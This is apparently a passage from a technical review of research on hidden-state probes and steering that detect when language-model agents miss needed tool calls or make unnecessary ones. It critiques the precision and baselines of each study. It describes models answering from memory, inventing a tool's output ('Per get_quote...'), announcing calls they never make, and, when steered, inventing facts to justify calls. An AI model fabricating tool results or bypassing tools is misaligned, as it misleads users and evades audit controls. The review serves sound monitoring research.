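| Probe's output | Model's action | Cheng and colleagues' diagnosis |
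|---|---|---|
| Tool required | Calls the tool | No error |
| No tool required | Answers directly | The model failed to recognise the need |
| Tool required | Answers directly | The model recognised the need but didn't act on it |
| No tool required | Calls the tool | Two errors cancelled out |

In Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on both tasks, most mismatches fell into the third category or its equivalent for unnecessary calls. Many of these mismatches had probe outputs near 0 or 1, which the team takes as evidence that uncertainty about need didn't cause them. The team calls the problem a "knowing-doing gap".

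The weakness is that a probe can predict need accurately without detecting anything the model believes or uses. Any accurate predictor, even one based only on the length of the numbers in the question, would make most errors look like failures to act, because an error counts as a failure of recognition only when the predictor is wrong.

For Qwen3-8B on arithmetic, a rule that always outputs "no tool required" would put all 1,526 unnecessary calls in the "failed to act" category and only the 140 missed calls in the other. So 92% of the errors would seem to arise after recognition, even though the rule doesn't use the question. For Llama-3.1-8B, where most errors are missed calls, the same rule would put only 22% in the "failed to act" category. In that case the probe must be providing real information about need, though this could still come from surface features of the question.

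Cheng and colleagues also don't say whether the tracing used held-out problems. Their plot of the probe's confidence covers all samples, 70% of which were training data. Each hidden state in these models has 4,096 entries, more than the number of examples in either training set (2,800 arithmetic problems and about 570 TruthfulQA questions). Unless the training penalised large weights, the probe could fit every label it was trained on. It would then make few recognition errors on its training problems, and its outputs there would be close to 0 or 1 whether or not the hidden states represented the need for a tool.

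A later experiment provides a partial check. The researchers forced the two models to follow the need probe on held-out problems, so the remaining mismatch rate was the probe's own error rate. Recognition failures can't exceed that rate, so in the rest of the original mismatches, the probe must have been right and the action wrong. Assuming the tracing used the same probe, such cases made up at least 77% of Qwen3-8B's held-out errors on arithmetic and at least 61% of Llama-3.1-8B's. On TruthfulQA, the minimum shares were only 35% and 45%. The claim that these cases are the majority therefore holds on new arithmetic problems, but the TruthfulQA figures don't settle it.

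### Steering and stated beliefs

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the action direction affects behaviour by adding it to hidden states on problems where the model had missed a call and subtracting it where the model had made an unnecessary one.

| Model and task | Missed calls corrected | Unnecessary calls corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 100.0% | 94.5% |
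| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 66.2% | 97.0% |

The researchers got these results after searching for a good steering strength, and they used the labels to choose which way to steer. The experiment therefore shows that steering can control whether the model calls a tool, but it provides little evidence about the need for one.

The paper concedes that the evidence from its need probe "remains correlational". It argues that steering along the probe's direction wouldn't be meaningful, because no output faithfully shows what a model believes about need. But tool calls are observable, and the question is whether need influences them. An experiment could test this by adding the need direction to the model's activations and checking whether the model calls tools more often.

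A null result from that test would still be hard to interpret. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that unregularised regression probes tend to find directions that fail under intervention, even when the probes predict well. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers a related objection to its own work on games, that a probe may capture only part of the representation that governs action. It replies that models' actions also fail to match the beliefs they state in words, which can be compared without a probe.

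In tool use, models' actions mostly match their stated beliefs. Cheng and colleagues asked the models whether they needed a tool, then let them answer. The models acted against their replies on 2% to 20% of arithmetic problems. On TruthfulQA, three models did so on 0% to 13% of questions, and Qwen3-4B did so on 36%. As reported above, the replies predicted need poorly. If a stated yes or no counts as the model's belief, the usual problem is therefore a wrong belief rather than a failure to act on a correct one.

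The team's explanation is that a model tends to stay consistent with a "yes" or "no" already in its context. This is plausible, and the model's stated beliefs may not reflect what it does when it isn't asked about them. But this is also a reason not to treat any single measure, including the probe, as the model's real belief.

### A default to call

Experiments that change the model's internal state can show more directly what influences the decision. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses 500 pairs of coding prompts that differ in a single verb. Qwen3-8B calls a tool when asked to "write" a function and replies in text when asked to "discuss" it. Gong and colleagues averaged the difference between the two prompts' hidden states over 300 pairs, at the last token in layer 24. Adding the resulting vector to the model's hidden state on held-out "discuss"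 prompts made it call a tool every time, and subtracting the vector on the "write" prompts stopped every call.

The same vector worked less reliably in long customer-service runs with 16 to 43 available tools. It caused a call at 70.0% of the steps where the model would have replied in text, and prevented 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. Random vectors of the same length changed the decision in 0.0% and 1.5% of these cases, respectively.

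Gong and colleagues also investigated the cause of the difference. The instructions and the tool-call template give the model a strong tendency to call a tool, with an average probability of 0.85 on neutrally worded coding requests. Verbs like "discuss" activate features in layers 21 to 23 that signal that a tool is unnecessary, and the probability falls to 0.004. The verb "write" leaves this tendency mostly unchanged.

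So at least one kind of signal that no tool is needed does affect the decision to call one. It differs from the kind Cheng and colleagues studied, since "discuss" changes what the user wants rather than what the model can do unaided. Still, it suggests a simpler explanation for Qwen3-8B's unnecessary calculator calls, which is that the prompt may create a default to call and an easy sum may do too little to suppress it. If so, the model need not have judged the calculator unnecessary. This is a guess, because the experiments didn't cover arithmetic, but steering along the suppressing features on easy sums would test it.

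### How early a probe can read the action

If a model reasons before it acts, anyone building a detector needs to know when the model's intention becomes readable. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained action probes on the reasoning models Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. They used When2Call and a second benchmark built from the Berkeley leaderboard, which mixes requests that suit the available tools with requests that don't.

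Just before the first reasoning token, the best probes had an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. The AUROC dipped when the reasoning was about 5% complete and returned to nearly 1 by the end. The early predictions matched those at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time, though agreement was lower for GPT-OSS-20B.

Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can encode a choice of action before they begin to deliberate. But the probes may instead be detecting features of the prompt that make the action predictable. Some When2Call prompts offer no tools, and on the Berkeley prompts a probe may only need to detect that the tool doesn't fit the request. The researchers don't compare the probes with a classifier given only the text.

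*Why2Speak* (2026), which studies when models decide to intervene, shows why that comparison matters. Before the model began reasoning, a probe could identify which of five types of intervention a case needed, with a balanced accuracy of 0.51. Accuracy fell to 0.34 by the end of the reasoning, compared with 0.20 for guessing. The paper attributes the early score mainly to the model's comprehension of the input rather than to a decision.

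Steering gives better evidence that the early signal matters. Esakkiraja and colleagues took the difference between the average hidden states before tool calls and before direct answers, and added or subtracted it. At the strongest setting, with reasoning on, the model's action changed in these shares of cases:

| Model and benchmark | Tool call suppressed | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
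| Qwen3-4B, Berkeley | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, Berkeley | 58% | 79% |

A control vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions. However, the researchers kept adding the steering vector while the model wrote its reasoning, so the changes don't show that the decision was fixed beforehand. With reasoning off, steering at the same strength changed Qwen3-4B's action on When2Call in only 18% of suppression cases and 29% of induction cases, so some of the effect probably came through the reasoning.

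The written reasoning often justified the induced call. In one example, a user asks the model to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. The model explains that it can't play music when it isn't steered, but sets the volume to 100 when it is. Two language-model judges agreed on how to classify 58 of Qwen3-4B's induced calls on When2Call. In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, default values or user wishes, and in the other five it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence that a call was needed.

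An early reading from the detector lets the application respond before the model generates a long chain of reasoning. But if up to a fifth of predictions change by the end of that reasoning, the application should read the score again before deciding whether to raise a warning.

### Requirements that a model misstates

*Structured but Silent* reports a gap between what probes can read and what models output. It divides need into three questions: whether the request requires outside information, whether it requires processing such as a calculation or comparison, and whether it asks for a change in the world. For a request to pay the largest utility bill due this month, the answer to all three is yes. The possible combinations of answers define eight classes of request.

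The researchers trained probes on 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. They also asked each model to classify the test requests, after giving it the definitions and four examples. The table gives the share of requests with all three answers correct. The text classifier does not use the models' hidden states, so its score is the same in every row.

| Model | Probe | Best text classifier | Model's own answers |
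|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 86.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 59.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.8% | 86.0% | 69.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 92.5% | 86.0% | 54.4% |

The probes beat the models' own answers by 25 to 38 points. But a text classifier trained on the same 1,600 examples beats those answers by 17 to 32 points without reading hidden states. Most of the gap could therefore come from training on the labels, and relatively little from information that is in the model but missing from its answers. According to the paper, other prompts or training might close the gap.

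The probes' advantage over the text classifiers is clearer on 220 requests with misleading wording. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests a live lookup, but the answer is already in the request. The probes got all three answers right 58% to 62% of the time, compared with 36% to 39% for the text classifiers. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain more than word patterns, and the same comparison would have strengthened the studies by Cheng et al. and Esakkiraja et al.

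The labels are the same for every model, though. The experiment also never lets a model call a tool, so it can't show whether information about a requirement affects the action. Its most useful result for a detector may be the probe for changes in the world, which was 99.2% accurate for Llama 3.1 8B on the main test. An application could use the probe's score to set a stricter threshold for payments and bookings than for lookups. But the model's own answers to the same question were almost as accurate, at 98.0%.

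## Catching missed calls

An agent can miss a tool call by answering from memory, by inventing the tool's output, or by announcing a call without writing a valid one. A need probe reads the prompt before the model replies, so in principle it can warn of any of these, though ordinary code can already catch many of the last two. In the main test on multi-step runs, Tatsat and Shater's probe flagged about three quarters of GPT-OSS 20B's missed calls, and probably a little over half of its flags were correct.

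### How a call goes missing

Suppose that a user asks for the live price of a share and the agent has a tool called get_quote.

| What the model does | Example reply | Can ordinary code catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from memory | "The price is $182." | No, this looks like any other direct answer |
| Invents the tool's output | "Per get_quote, the price is $182." | Yes, by comparing the tools named in the reply with the calls that ran |
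| Announces a call it never makes | "I'll check the price with get_quote." | Usually, because the reply promises a call and the log has none |

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) measured how often 19 models skipped a tool on 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each question asks for a value that a simulated tool supplies. The value was chosen to differ from the one a model would probably remember, so an answer from memory is usually wrong. Skip rates ranged from 11.8% for Grok-4.3 to 28.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which more often called the tool and ignored the result. It also called tools on 98% of the questions that needed none, yet skipped 20.6% of the necessary calls, so a strong tendency to call tools doesn't prevent missed calls.

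These rates combine all three kinds of missed call, because Soni counts a tool as skipped whenever no valid call runs. The labels are also noisier than necessary. The log records whether a call ran, but the final label is a majority vote among two language models and a rule that checks the log. The raters' agreement on skipped tools was only 89%.

Two other models, glm-4-9b and mistral-7b, made no clean calls on the questions that required one. Several of their answers still read as if a tool had run, with "Per" followed by the tool's name and plausible values. The benchmark's prompt prescribes an answer format, which may have encouraged this wording. Soni left both models out of the main ranking and warns that faulty parsing may have lost some of mistral-7b's calls.

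The Llama models in When2Tool give the clearest example of calls that a model announces but never makes. Sun and colleagues told six models to reason before acting about whether they needed a tool. The four Qwen models kept calling tools, but the two Llama models almost completely stopped. The table covers 2,250 single-step tasks.

| Model | Calls, ordinary prompt | Calls, told to reason first | Accuracy, ordinary prompt | Accuracy, told to reason first |
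|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 3,700 | 2 | 79.5% | 31.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4,377 | 0 | 83.1% | 47.9% |

Both models wrote that they intended to call a tool but didn't produce a valid call. Their accuracy was even lower than in the runs without tools (42.7% and 53.0%, including the three-step tasks), presumably because a model that ends its reply by saying it will look something up hasn't given an answer.

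Llama expressed the need for a tool when it wrote that it would call one, but it failed to write the call in the right format. Sun and colleagues instead describe this result as their most striking evidence that a model can encode the need for a tool without being able to express it, since their need probes had an AUROC above 0.9 for both models.

A detector that warns of a missed call only when need is high and intention is low could overlook these cases, because intention is high in them. The application should also check each finished reply for a valid call.

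A model can also miss calls partway through a run. On When2Tool's three-step tasks with the ordinary prompt, the two Llama models averaged about 2.2 calls per task, while the three larger Qwen models averaged 3.3 to 3.8. With a prompt that required tool use, Llama-3.3-70B's average rose to 2.8 and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 77.8%, which suggests that many of the missing calls had mattered. Llama-3.1-8B made a similar number of extra calls, but its accuracy rose by only 2 points. These misses are easy to overlook in a log because the run's other calls look normal.

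### How many flags are correct

Tatsat and Shater replayed 760 held-out episodes with GPT-OSS 20B. The model made no call on 343 (34.2%) of the steps that required one. The probe, which reads sparse autoencoder features, flagged about 258 (75%) of these missed calls.

They don't report how often the probe flagged a direct answer that was correct, so its precision has to be estimated. The first step is to find the number of steps that required a tool:

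$$\frac{343}{0.342} \approx 1{,}003$$

The number of steps that required no tool, $N$, follows from two other figures. GPT-OSS took the right action on 78.6% of all steps, and it made an unnecessary call on 7.7% of the no-tool steps:

$$\frac{(1{,}003 - 343) + 0.923N}{1{,}003 + N} = 0.786, \qquad N \approx 937$$

These estimates are probably about right, because they are close to the 1,002 tool steps and 933 no-tool steps on which Tatsat and Shater tested their raw probe.

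GPT-OSS answered directly on about 865 of the 937 no-tool steps. In the held-out test, the probe gave a false alarm on 225 of 966 no-tool steps. At the same rate, it would wrongly flag about 201 of these 865 direct answers:

$$865 \cdot \frac{225}{966} \approx 201, \qquad \text{precision} \approx \frac{258}{258 + 201} \approx 56\%$$

This calculation assumes that the 78.6% measures only whether the model called a tool, not whether it named the right one. It also assumes that false alarms are equally common whether GPT-OSS called a tool or answered directly. The second assumption matters more, but its effect is limited. The probe would give about 218 false alarms over all 937 no-tool steps. If these included all 72 steps with an unnecessary call, 146 false alarms would remain and precision would be 64%. If they included none of the 72, precision would be 54%.

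The baseline, flagging every direct answer, would catch all 343 missed calls, but only 28% of its 1,208 flags would be correct. The probe roughly doubles the precision and cuts the number of flags to about 459, but it fails to detect 85 of the missed calls. This is an improvement, although someone reviewing the flags would still have to read about 200 false ones.

The probe's 75% recall on missed calls is almost the same as its 74% recall on all tool-required steps in the held-out test. A probe that mainly detected the model's intention to call a tool would do much worse on missed calls, where the model presumably had no such intention. This is fairly good evidence that the probe detects something closer to whether a tool is needed, or at least whether the step is the kind on which the recorded agent called one.

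The precision would be lower for an agent that missed fewer calls. If GPT-OSS had missed only 5% of the necessary calls, the probe would catch about 38 of 50 at the same recall but still raise the 201 false flags, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The recorded agent's own mistakes could also make these estimates too high or too low.

### One conversation, step by step

In the financial conversation described earlier (number 3344 in Tatsat and Shater's data), the need score was 0.881 for the Tesla request but only 0.021 for the Emerson request and 0.060 for the IBM request. The Emerson and IBM requests, which the main text omits, seem to need outside data as much as the Tesla request does.

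The paper's appendix lists the scores without the correct labels, but readers can guess the labels from the order of the steps. After a tool call, an agent has to act again before the user's next message. So a step was probably a tool call if the next step is on the same request, and a direct answer if the next step is on a new one. The last column below uses this reasoning, which assumes that the appendix lists every step.

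| Latest request | Need scores, in order | What the recorded agent probably did |
|---|---|---|
| Suncor: confirming the ticker and API key | 0.689, 0.030 | Call, answer |
| Emerson's income and cash flow | 0.021 | Answer |
| IBM's overview and ratios | 0.060 | Answer |
| Upcoming share listings | 0.846, 0.252 | Call, answer |
| Healthcare and senior living | 0.923 | Answer |
| Johnson & Johnson's earnings dates | 0.632, 0.163, 0.040 | Call, call, answer |
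| Brookdale's balance sheet | 0.548, 0.129 | Call, answer |
| The Trade Desk's balance sheet | 0.656, 0.076 | Call, answer |
| Tesla's income statement | 0.881, 0.202 | Call, unknown |

At a threshold of 0.5, the probe's predictions match these inferred labels on 13 of 15 steps. It gives a false alarm on the healthcare request and fails to detect the second Johnson & Johnson call. The low Emerson and IBM scores count as correct because the recorded agent apparently answered both requests without a call.

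It isn't clear why an agent would respond to a question about Emerson's cash flow without looking it up. It may already have had the data, replied with a question of its own, or answered from memory. If it answered from memory, the recording contains a missed call and the label is wrong. A probe trained on many labels like that would learn to ignore missed calls, so it wouldn't flag GPT-OSS for quoting Emerson's cash flow from memory at this step.

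The omitted scores help answer the earlier objection that the probe may only detect whether the latest message came from the user. Emerson and IBM were both new requests, yet the Emerson score is the lowest in the conversation. A rule that predicts a call after every new request, and at no other time, would match the inferred labels on only 11 of the 15 steps.

A second conversation, about buying Bitcoin at regular intervals, gives a similar result. The probe agrees with the inferred labels on 12 of 15 steps, and the simple rule agrees on 7. But seven of the probe's 16 scores lie between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with one of 16 in the first conversation, so a small change in the threshold would change many of the flags.

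Two conversations picked as illustrations aren't enough to draw a conclusion, but the same comparison could be run on every held-out step. The appendix also doesn't report what GPT-OSS did at each step, so neither conversation shows the probe catching an actual missed call.

### Whether anyone has measured "tool bypass"

Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, call it "tool bypass" when a model produces an output itself instead of calling the tool, for example by simulating the calculation. They point out that this also bypasses security and audit controls. Tool bypass is one of five errors their detector is meant to catch. The others are calling a function that doesn't exist, choosing an unsuitable function, giving invalid arguments and leaving out required ones.

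The Amazon team took conversations from Glaive, a public dataset of tool calls, and built five agents for calculations in areas such as personal finance and health. For each case, they removed the reference call from the prompt and had the model respond. They labelled the response correct if its function name and arguments matched the reference after normalisation, and an error otherwise. Every case had a reference call, so the test didn't cover unnecessary calls.

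According to their method section, the detector reads the model's last layer at three places in the finished call:

$$z = \left[\, h_{\text{name}} \,;\; \bar{h}_{\text{arguments}} \,;\; h_{\text{end}} \,\right]$$

$h_{\text{name}}$ is the hidden state at the first token of the function's name, $\bar{h}_{\text{arguments}}$ is the average hidden state over the argument tokens, and $h_{\text{end}}$ is the hidden state at the closing bracket. A small neural network estimates the probability of an error from $z$.

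A model that bypasses the tool writes no function name, arguments or closing bracket, so $z$ is undefined for missed calls. The detector may have used something simpler. The input sizes that Healy and colleagues report, such as 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B, match one hidden state rather than three. They also recommend an average over the whole sequence, which could be computed for a direct answer too. But they don't say whether they kept the responses without a call, or how many there were.

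Their results are for all errors together:

| Model | Errors | Errors caught | Flags that were correct | Accuracy | Accuracy of never flagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 587 of 2,411 | 53% | 86% | 86% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,036 of 2,411 | 61% | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen-7B | 333 of 2,000 | 62% | 34% | 74% | 83% |

For Qwen-7B, the detector is less accurate than a rule that never flags anything. For GPT-OSS, it missed almost half of the errors. A table in the paper's summary, described as showing performance on errors, gives a recall of 86% for GPT-OSS, but the detailed results show that this is an average over correct and incorrect calls.

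This mistake affects the comparison with simpler methods. Healy and colleagues say their detector has higher recall than two baselines that run the model three times and check whether the answers agree. When recall is measured on errors, this is true only for Qwen-7B, where the detector catches 62% of errors and the better baseline catches 45%. The baselines catch 79% of GPT-OSS's errors and 73% of Llama's, with almost no false flags, although running the model three times takes more compute.

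Even the detector's corrected scores may be too high. The cases for GPT-OSS and Llama each add up to 2,411, the size of the full dataset, although the team describes keeping only 20% for testing. If the table includes training examples, the detector would do worse on new ones.

Healy and colleagues don't report a separate score for bypass, so their results don't show whether the detector caught any cases of it. In their description of live use, the detector starts only after the model has written a call, so it would never run when the model bypasses a tool. Yeats and colleagues later criticised the study for covering only three models and one layer, and extended it to 18 models and several layers. But they also read only finished calls, so neither study measured bypass.

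## Catching unnecessary calls

Language models often call tools for tasks they can do alone, and telling them to call tools less often also removes calls they need. A detector can use a low need score to warn of an unnecessary call before the model writes it, or use the finished request to flag the call afterwards. The evidence for both methods is thin. Tatsat and Shater's results imply that only about one in four early warnings would be correct, and the largest study of finished calls includes very few unnecessary ones.

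### How often models call without need

When2Tool's default prompt offers tools but includes no instructions on when to use them. With this prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy single-step tasks, and Qwen3-1.7B made 864. Sun and colleagues conclude that models use tools by default whenever tools are available.

Some of those calls were necessary. Llama-3.3-70B solves about 75% of easy tasks without tools, so if it spread its calls evenly, about 1,100 of the 1,482 went to tasks it could do alone. Qwen3-1.7B solves only 37%, and the same arithmetic gives about 320 unnecessary calls out of 864. (Both estimates are rough, since the no-tool accuracy also covers three-step tasks.)

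Proprietary models also make unnecessary calls. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models school-level maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They called a problem simple for a model if it got at least half of eight attempts right without tools. On simple problems, GPT-5.2 averaged 0.10 calls per problem, Gemini 3 averaged 0.86 and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 0.98. ReTool-32B, an open model trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, averaged 3.09. The six proprietary and other API models averaged 0.53 calls on simple problems and 0.58 on complex ones, so their number of calls depended little on whether they could solve the problem without tools.

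Access to tools also lowered accuracy on simple problems for 14 of the 16 models. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.3% to 95.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B from 88.6% to 39.4%. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the clutter that needless calls add to the context, but this can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.2 called a tool on at most one simple problem in ten, so to account for its drop, more than 40% of those calls would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one. The tool instructions may lower accuracy even when the model makes no call. Some of the drop may also come from how the problems were sorted, because a model that was lucky in its eight attempts without tools would tend to do worse in any new set of attempts.

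Training seems to be one cause of over-calling. Wang and colleagues argued, without an experiment, that rewarding only correct final answers teaches an agent to rely on tools, and that the agent's own reasoning stops improving. Zeng and colleagues tracked a model during such training and saw its tool calls rise by as much as 65%. When they also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 66.7% for a 7B model and 60.7% for a 32B model, with no loss of accuracy. These results support the claim about reliance but not the one about reasoning.

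### Why asking for fewer calls doesn't work well

The obvious remedy is to change the prompt. Sun and colleagues tried one that describes tools as expensive and asks the model to use them sparingly. To see what this cost, they divided the change in accuracy, in percentage points, by the number of calls saved per task. On medium tasks, Qwen3-4B lost 20.7 points and saved 0.86 calls per task:

$$\frac{-20.7}{0.86} \approx -24.1$$

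So every 100 calls saved cost about 24 correct answers. The table gives the average over six models and the result for Qwen3-4B.

| Tasks | Calls saved per task, average | Change in accuracy, average | Cost per saved call, average | Cost per saved call, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.55 | -6.3 | -11.3 | -17.3 |
| Medium | 0.47 | -7.9 | -16.9 | -24.1 |
| Hard | 0.35 | -11.1 | -31.5 | -42.4 |

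For Qwen3-4B, each call dropped on a hard task lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much as each call dropped on an easy task. Part of this gap arises because hard tasks need tools more often, so even a prompt that removed calls at random would lower accuracy more on them. The number of calls dropped is a better measure of whether the prompt is selective. The models dropped more calls on easy tasks than on hard ones, so the prompt was somewhat selective, and Sun and colleagues' description of the reduction as indiscriminate is a little too strong. But the models still dropped many calls they needed.

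A likely reason is that the instruction discourages tool calls on every task. To drop only the unnecessary calls, the model would have to judge which tasks it can do without a tool, and Cheng and colleagues found that models judge this poorly when asked.

The two Llama models are exceptions. With the same prompt, Llama-3.3-70B made 3,431 calls on the 2,250 single-step tasks, down from 4,377, and its accuracy rose by 1.1 points. Llama-3.1-8B also made fewer calls, and its accuracy rose by 2.0 points. The prompt is therefore worth trying before building a detector, but it doesn't solve the problem, because Llama-3.3-70B still made about 1,100 calls on the 750 easy tasks.

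Other prompts did no better overall. Telling the models to use tools "only if necessary" reduced calls by only 0.06 per task on average. Asking Qwen3-14B to reason first, as well as to use tools sparingly, reduced the loss per avoided call on easy tasks from 14.9 points to 6.6, but the loss on hard tasks was still 34.7 points.

### Extra calls on the Berkeley leaderboard

The highest published rates of unnecessary calls come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can abstain from calling as well as whether they call correctly, according to Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. Tatsat and Shater ran two models on its multi-step tasks:

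| Model | Missed calls, share of tool-required steps | Unnecessary calls, share of no-tool steps | Steps that match the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10.8% | 56.3% | 83.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2% | 98.5% | 87.6% |

These rates imply that few steps required no tool. If $s$ is their share, GPT-OSS's mismatches give

$$0.108(1 - s) + 0.563s = 0.164, \qquad s \approx 0.12$$

Gemma's figures give the same 12%. An agent that called a tool at every step would therefore match the labels about 88% of the time, which is almost exactly Gemma's score. GPT-OSS is more selective than Gemma but matches the labels less often, because it misses more of the necessary calls, which make up most of the test.

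The rate of unnecessary calls also depends on the setting. GPT-OSS made them on only 7.7% of no-tool steps in the Nemotron replay. Tatsat and Shater suggest that the leaderboard's format puts more pressure on models to call a tool.

It isn't clear how many of the extra calls did any harm, because any call is labeled an error if the reference has none at that step. In one trading episode, the reference calls place an order, look up its details, cancel it, check the account and open a support ticket. If an agent made these calls and then looked the order up again to confirm the cancellation, the second lookup would count as unnecessary, even though it changes nothing and a careful clerk might do the same.

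The leaderboard checks both the final state of the simulated system and the agent's responses. A redundant lookup would pass the first check because it leaves the state unchanged, so the 56.3% and 98.5% are best read as rates of departure from the reference. Tatsat and Shater sort tools into risk levels, so they could also have reported how many of the extra calls were lookups and how many sent, bought or deleted something.

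### Warning before the call

Tatsat and Shater propose flagging planned calls with a low need score, but they don't report how well this works. They say in their methods section that they report warning rates for unnecessary calls, but their results give only the share of missed calls that the probe flagged, about 75%.

The missing figure can be estimated from their other results. By the earlier estimate, the Nemotron replay had about 1,003 steps that required a tool and 937 that didn't. GPT-OSS made about 660 necessary calls and 72 unnecessary ones. On held-out data, the probe gave a low score to 77% of no-tool steps, which would be about 55 of the 72 unnecessary calls. It also gave a low score to 26% of tool-required steps, or about 261 in the replay. Of these, 85 were missed calls that it failed to flag, which leaves 176 necessary calls with a low score:

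$$\text{precision} \approx \frac{55}{55 + 176} \approx 24\%$$

This assumes that the probe does as well on no-tool steps where GPT-OSS called a tool as on other no-tool steps. Even if it caught all 72 unnecessary calls, its precision would be 29%. Flagging every call would give 10% precision, so the probe helps. But an application that blocked every flagged call would stop about three necessary calls for each unnecessary one.

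The same probe's warnings of missed calls were probably right a little over half the time. Most of the difference arises because GPT-OSS missed nearly five times as many calls on Nemotron as it made unnecessarily. For an agent that makes many unnecessary calls, as Llama-3.3-70B does on easy tasks, a larger share of the unnecessary-call warnings would be correct. A more accurate probe would also help. With the error rates of Tatsat and Shater's raw probe, about a third of these warnings would be correct.

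PRISMS, the detector built from single neurons, scores much better on unnecessary calls, but only on prompts that offer no suitable tool. Recognising that no tool fits the request is a different problem from recognising that a suitable tool is unnecessary. Calling an irrelevant tool is also a common error. Zeng and colleagues report that when every tool on offer is irrelevant, leading models call one about 20% of the time and open models about 37%.

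### Reading the finished call

A probe run after the call is finished can also use the call's arguments. The application has to spend compute generating the call first, but that compute is trivial when the call makes a payment or deletes something.

Yeats and colleagues tested this on 18 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered 750 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard (600 with Python tools, 100 with Java and 50 with JavaScript). The leaderboard's checker sorted each response into one of the seven categories described earlier. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the last token in every fifth layer and trained a separate logistic regression for each layer to distinguish correct calls from errors, treating all six kinds of error as one class. They trained on 70% of the responses and tested on the other 30%. They left out models with too many errors,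 and 14 remained.

For most of these models, AUROC was above 0.80 at most layers. It tended to peak in the middle to late layers, and was about 0.06 higher for the 70B models than for those around 8B. The team also reports AUPR, the average precision of the flags as the threshold moves from catching no errors to catching them all. Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of calls that are errors, so they divide by that share. Most models scored above 3.5. If 15% of calls are errors, a score of 3.5 corresponds to an average precision of about 53%.

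To catch 90% of the errors, the probes also had to flag about 34% of correct calls for the 70B models and 50–60% for the smaller ones. The four 70B models made errors on about 11% of calls on average, so only about one in four flags for these models would be correct.

### How much of this applies to unnecessary calls

Unnecessary calls are one of the six error types, but the 14 models made only about 87 in total, or 6% of all their errors. Each model made between 1 and 28. Qwen3-8B made seven, so its test set would have had about two. Yeats and colleagues don't score this category separately, and a probe could misclassify every unnecessary call with little effect on the overall AUROC.

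Every request in the study also needed a tool, so the unnecessary calls were presumably extra ones made alongside a needed call, not calls like using a calculator for 12 + 7. The team didn't use the leaderboard's tests with irrelevant tools. The study is therefore only indirect evidence that a probe on finished calls can detect unnecessary ones.

In the closest thing to a test on unnecessary calls, Yeats and colleagues trained probes on wrong values, missing parameters and unparseable output, then tested them on error types not seen in training, which were unnecessary calls, invented names and wrong argument types. AUROC was above 0.75 for many models, and again higher for the large ones. They conclude that the probes detect a general sense of an incorrect call. But about three quarters of the errors in the test group were wrong argument types, and only about one in six was an unnecessary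 call.

The programming language may explain some of both results. Qwen3-8B got 59 of the 150 Java and JavaScript requests wrong, but only 25 of the 600 Python ones. A rule that flags every Java or JavaScript call would catch 70% of its errors and falsely flag 14% of its correct calls. For a yes-or-no rule like this,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + 0.70 - 0.14}{2} = 0.78$$

Across the 14 models, the same rule would score between about 0.68 and 0.79. The probes did better. The rule would score only about 0.02 higher for the 70B models than for the small ones, so programming language doesn't explain most of the larger models' advantage. Still, 0.5 is the wrong baseline for these probes. The shortcut could also work on unseen error types if those errors are concentrated in Java and JavaScript too. Testing the probes on Python alone would show whether they rely on it, but Yeats and colleagues don't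 report that test.

The comparison of training methods has a related problem. Probes worked better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (AUROC 0.90 to 0.95) than on Hermes-3 (0.72 to 0.83), a version of the same base model tuned for tool use. But 79% of the Llama model's errors were wrong argument types, compared with about 31% for Hermes-3. Wrong types may be easier for a probe to detect, and ordinary code can catch them anyway.

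### Comparing a probe with the model's own uncertainty

Once the call exists, the application can also check how sure the model was of each token as it wrote the call. This requires no training. Bhandari and Lingthep (2026), in *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, compared such a signal with probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Their probes read the last layer at the last token of the prompt, before the call. The uncertainty signal was the average entropy of the call's tokens. These are the AUROCs for detecting wrong calls on ordinary tasks, without attacks:

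| Model | Probe, before the call | Entropy of the written call |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.70 | 0.74 |

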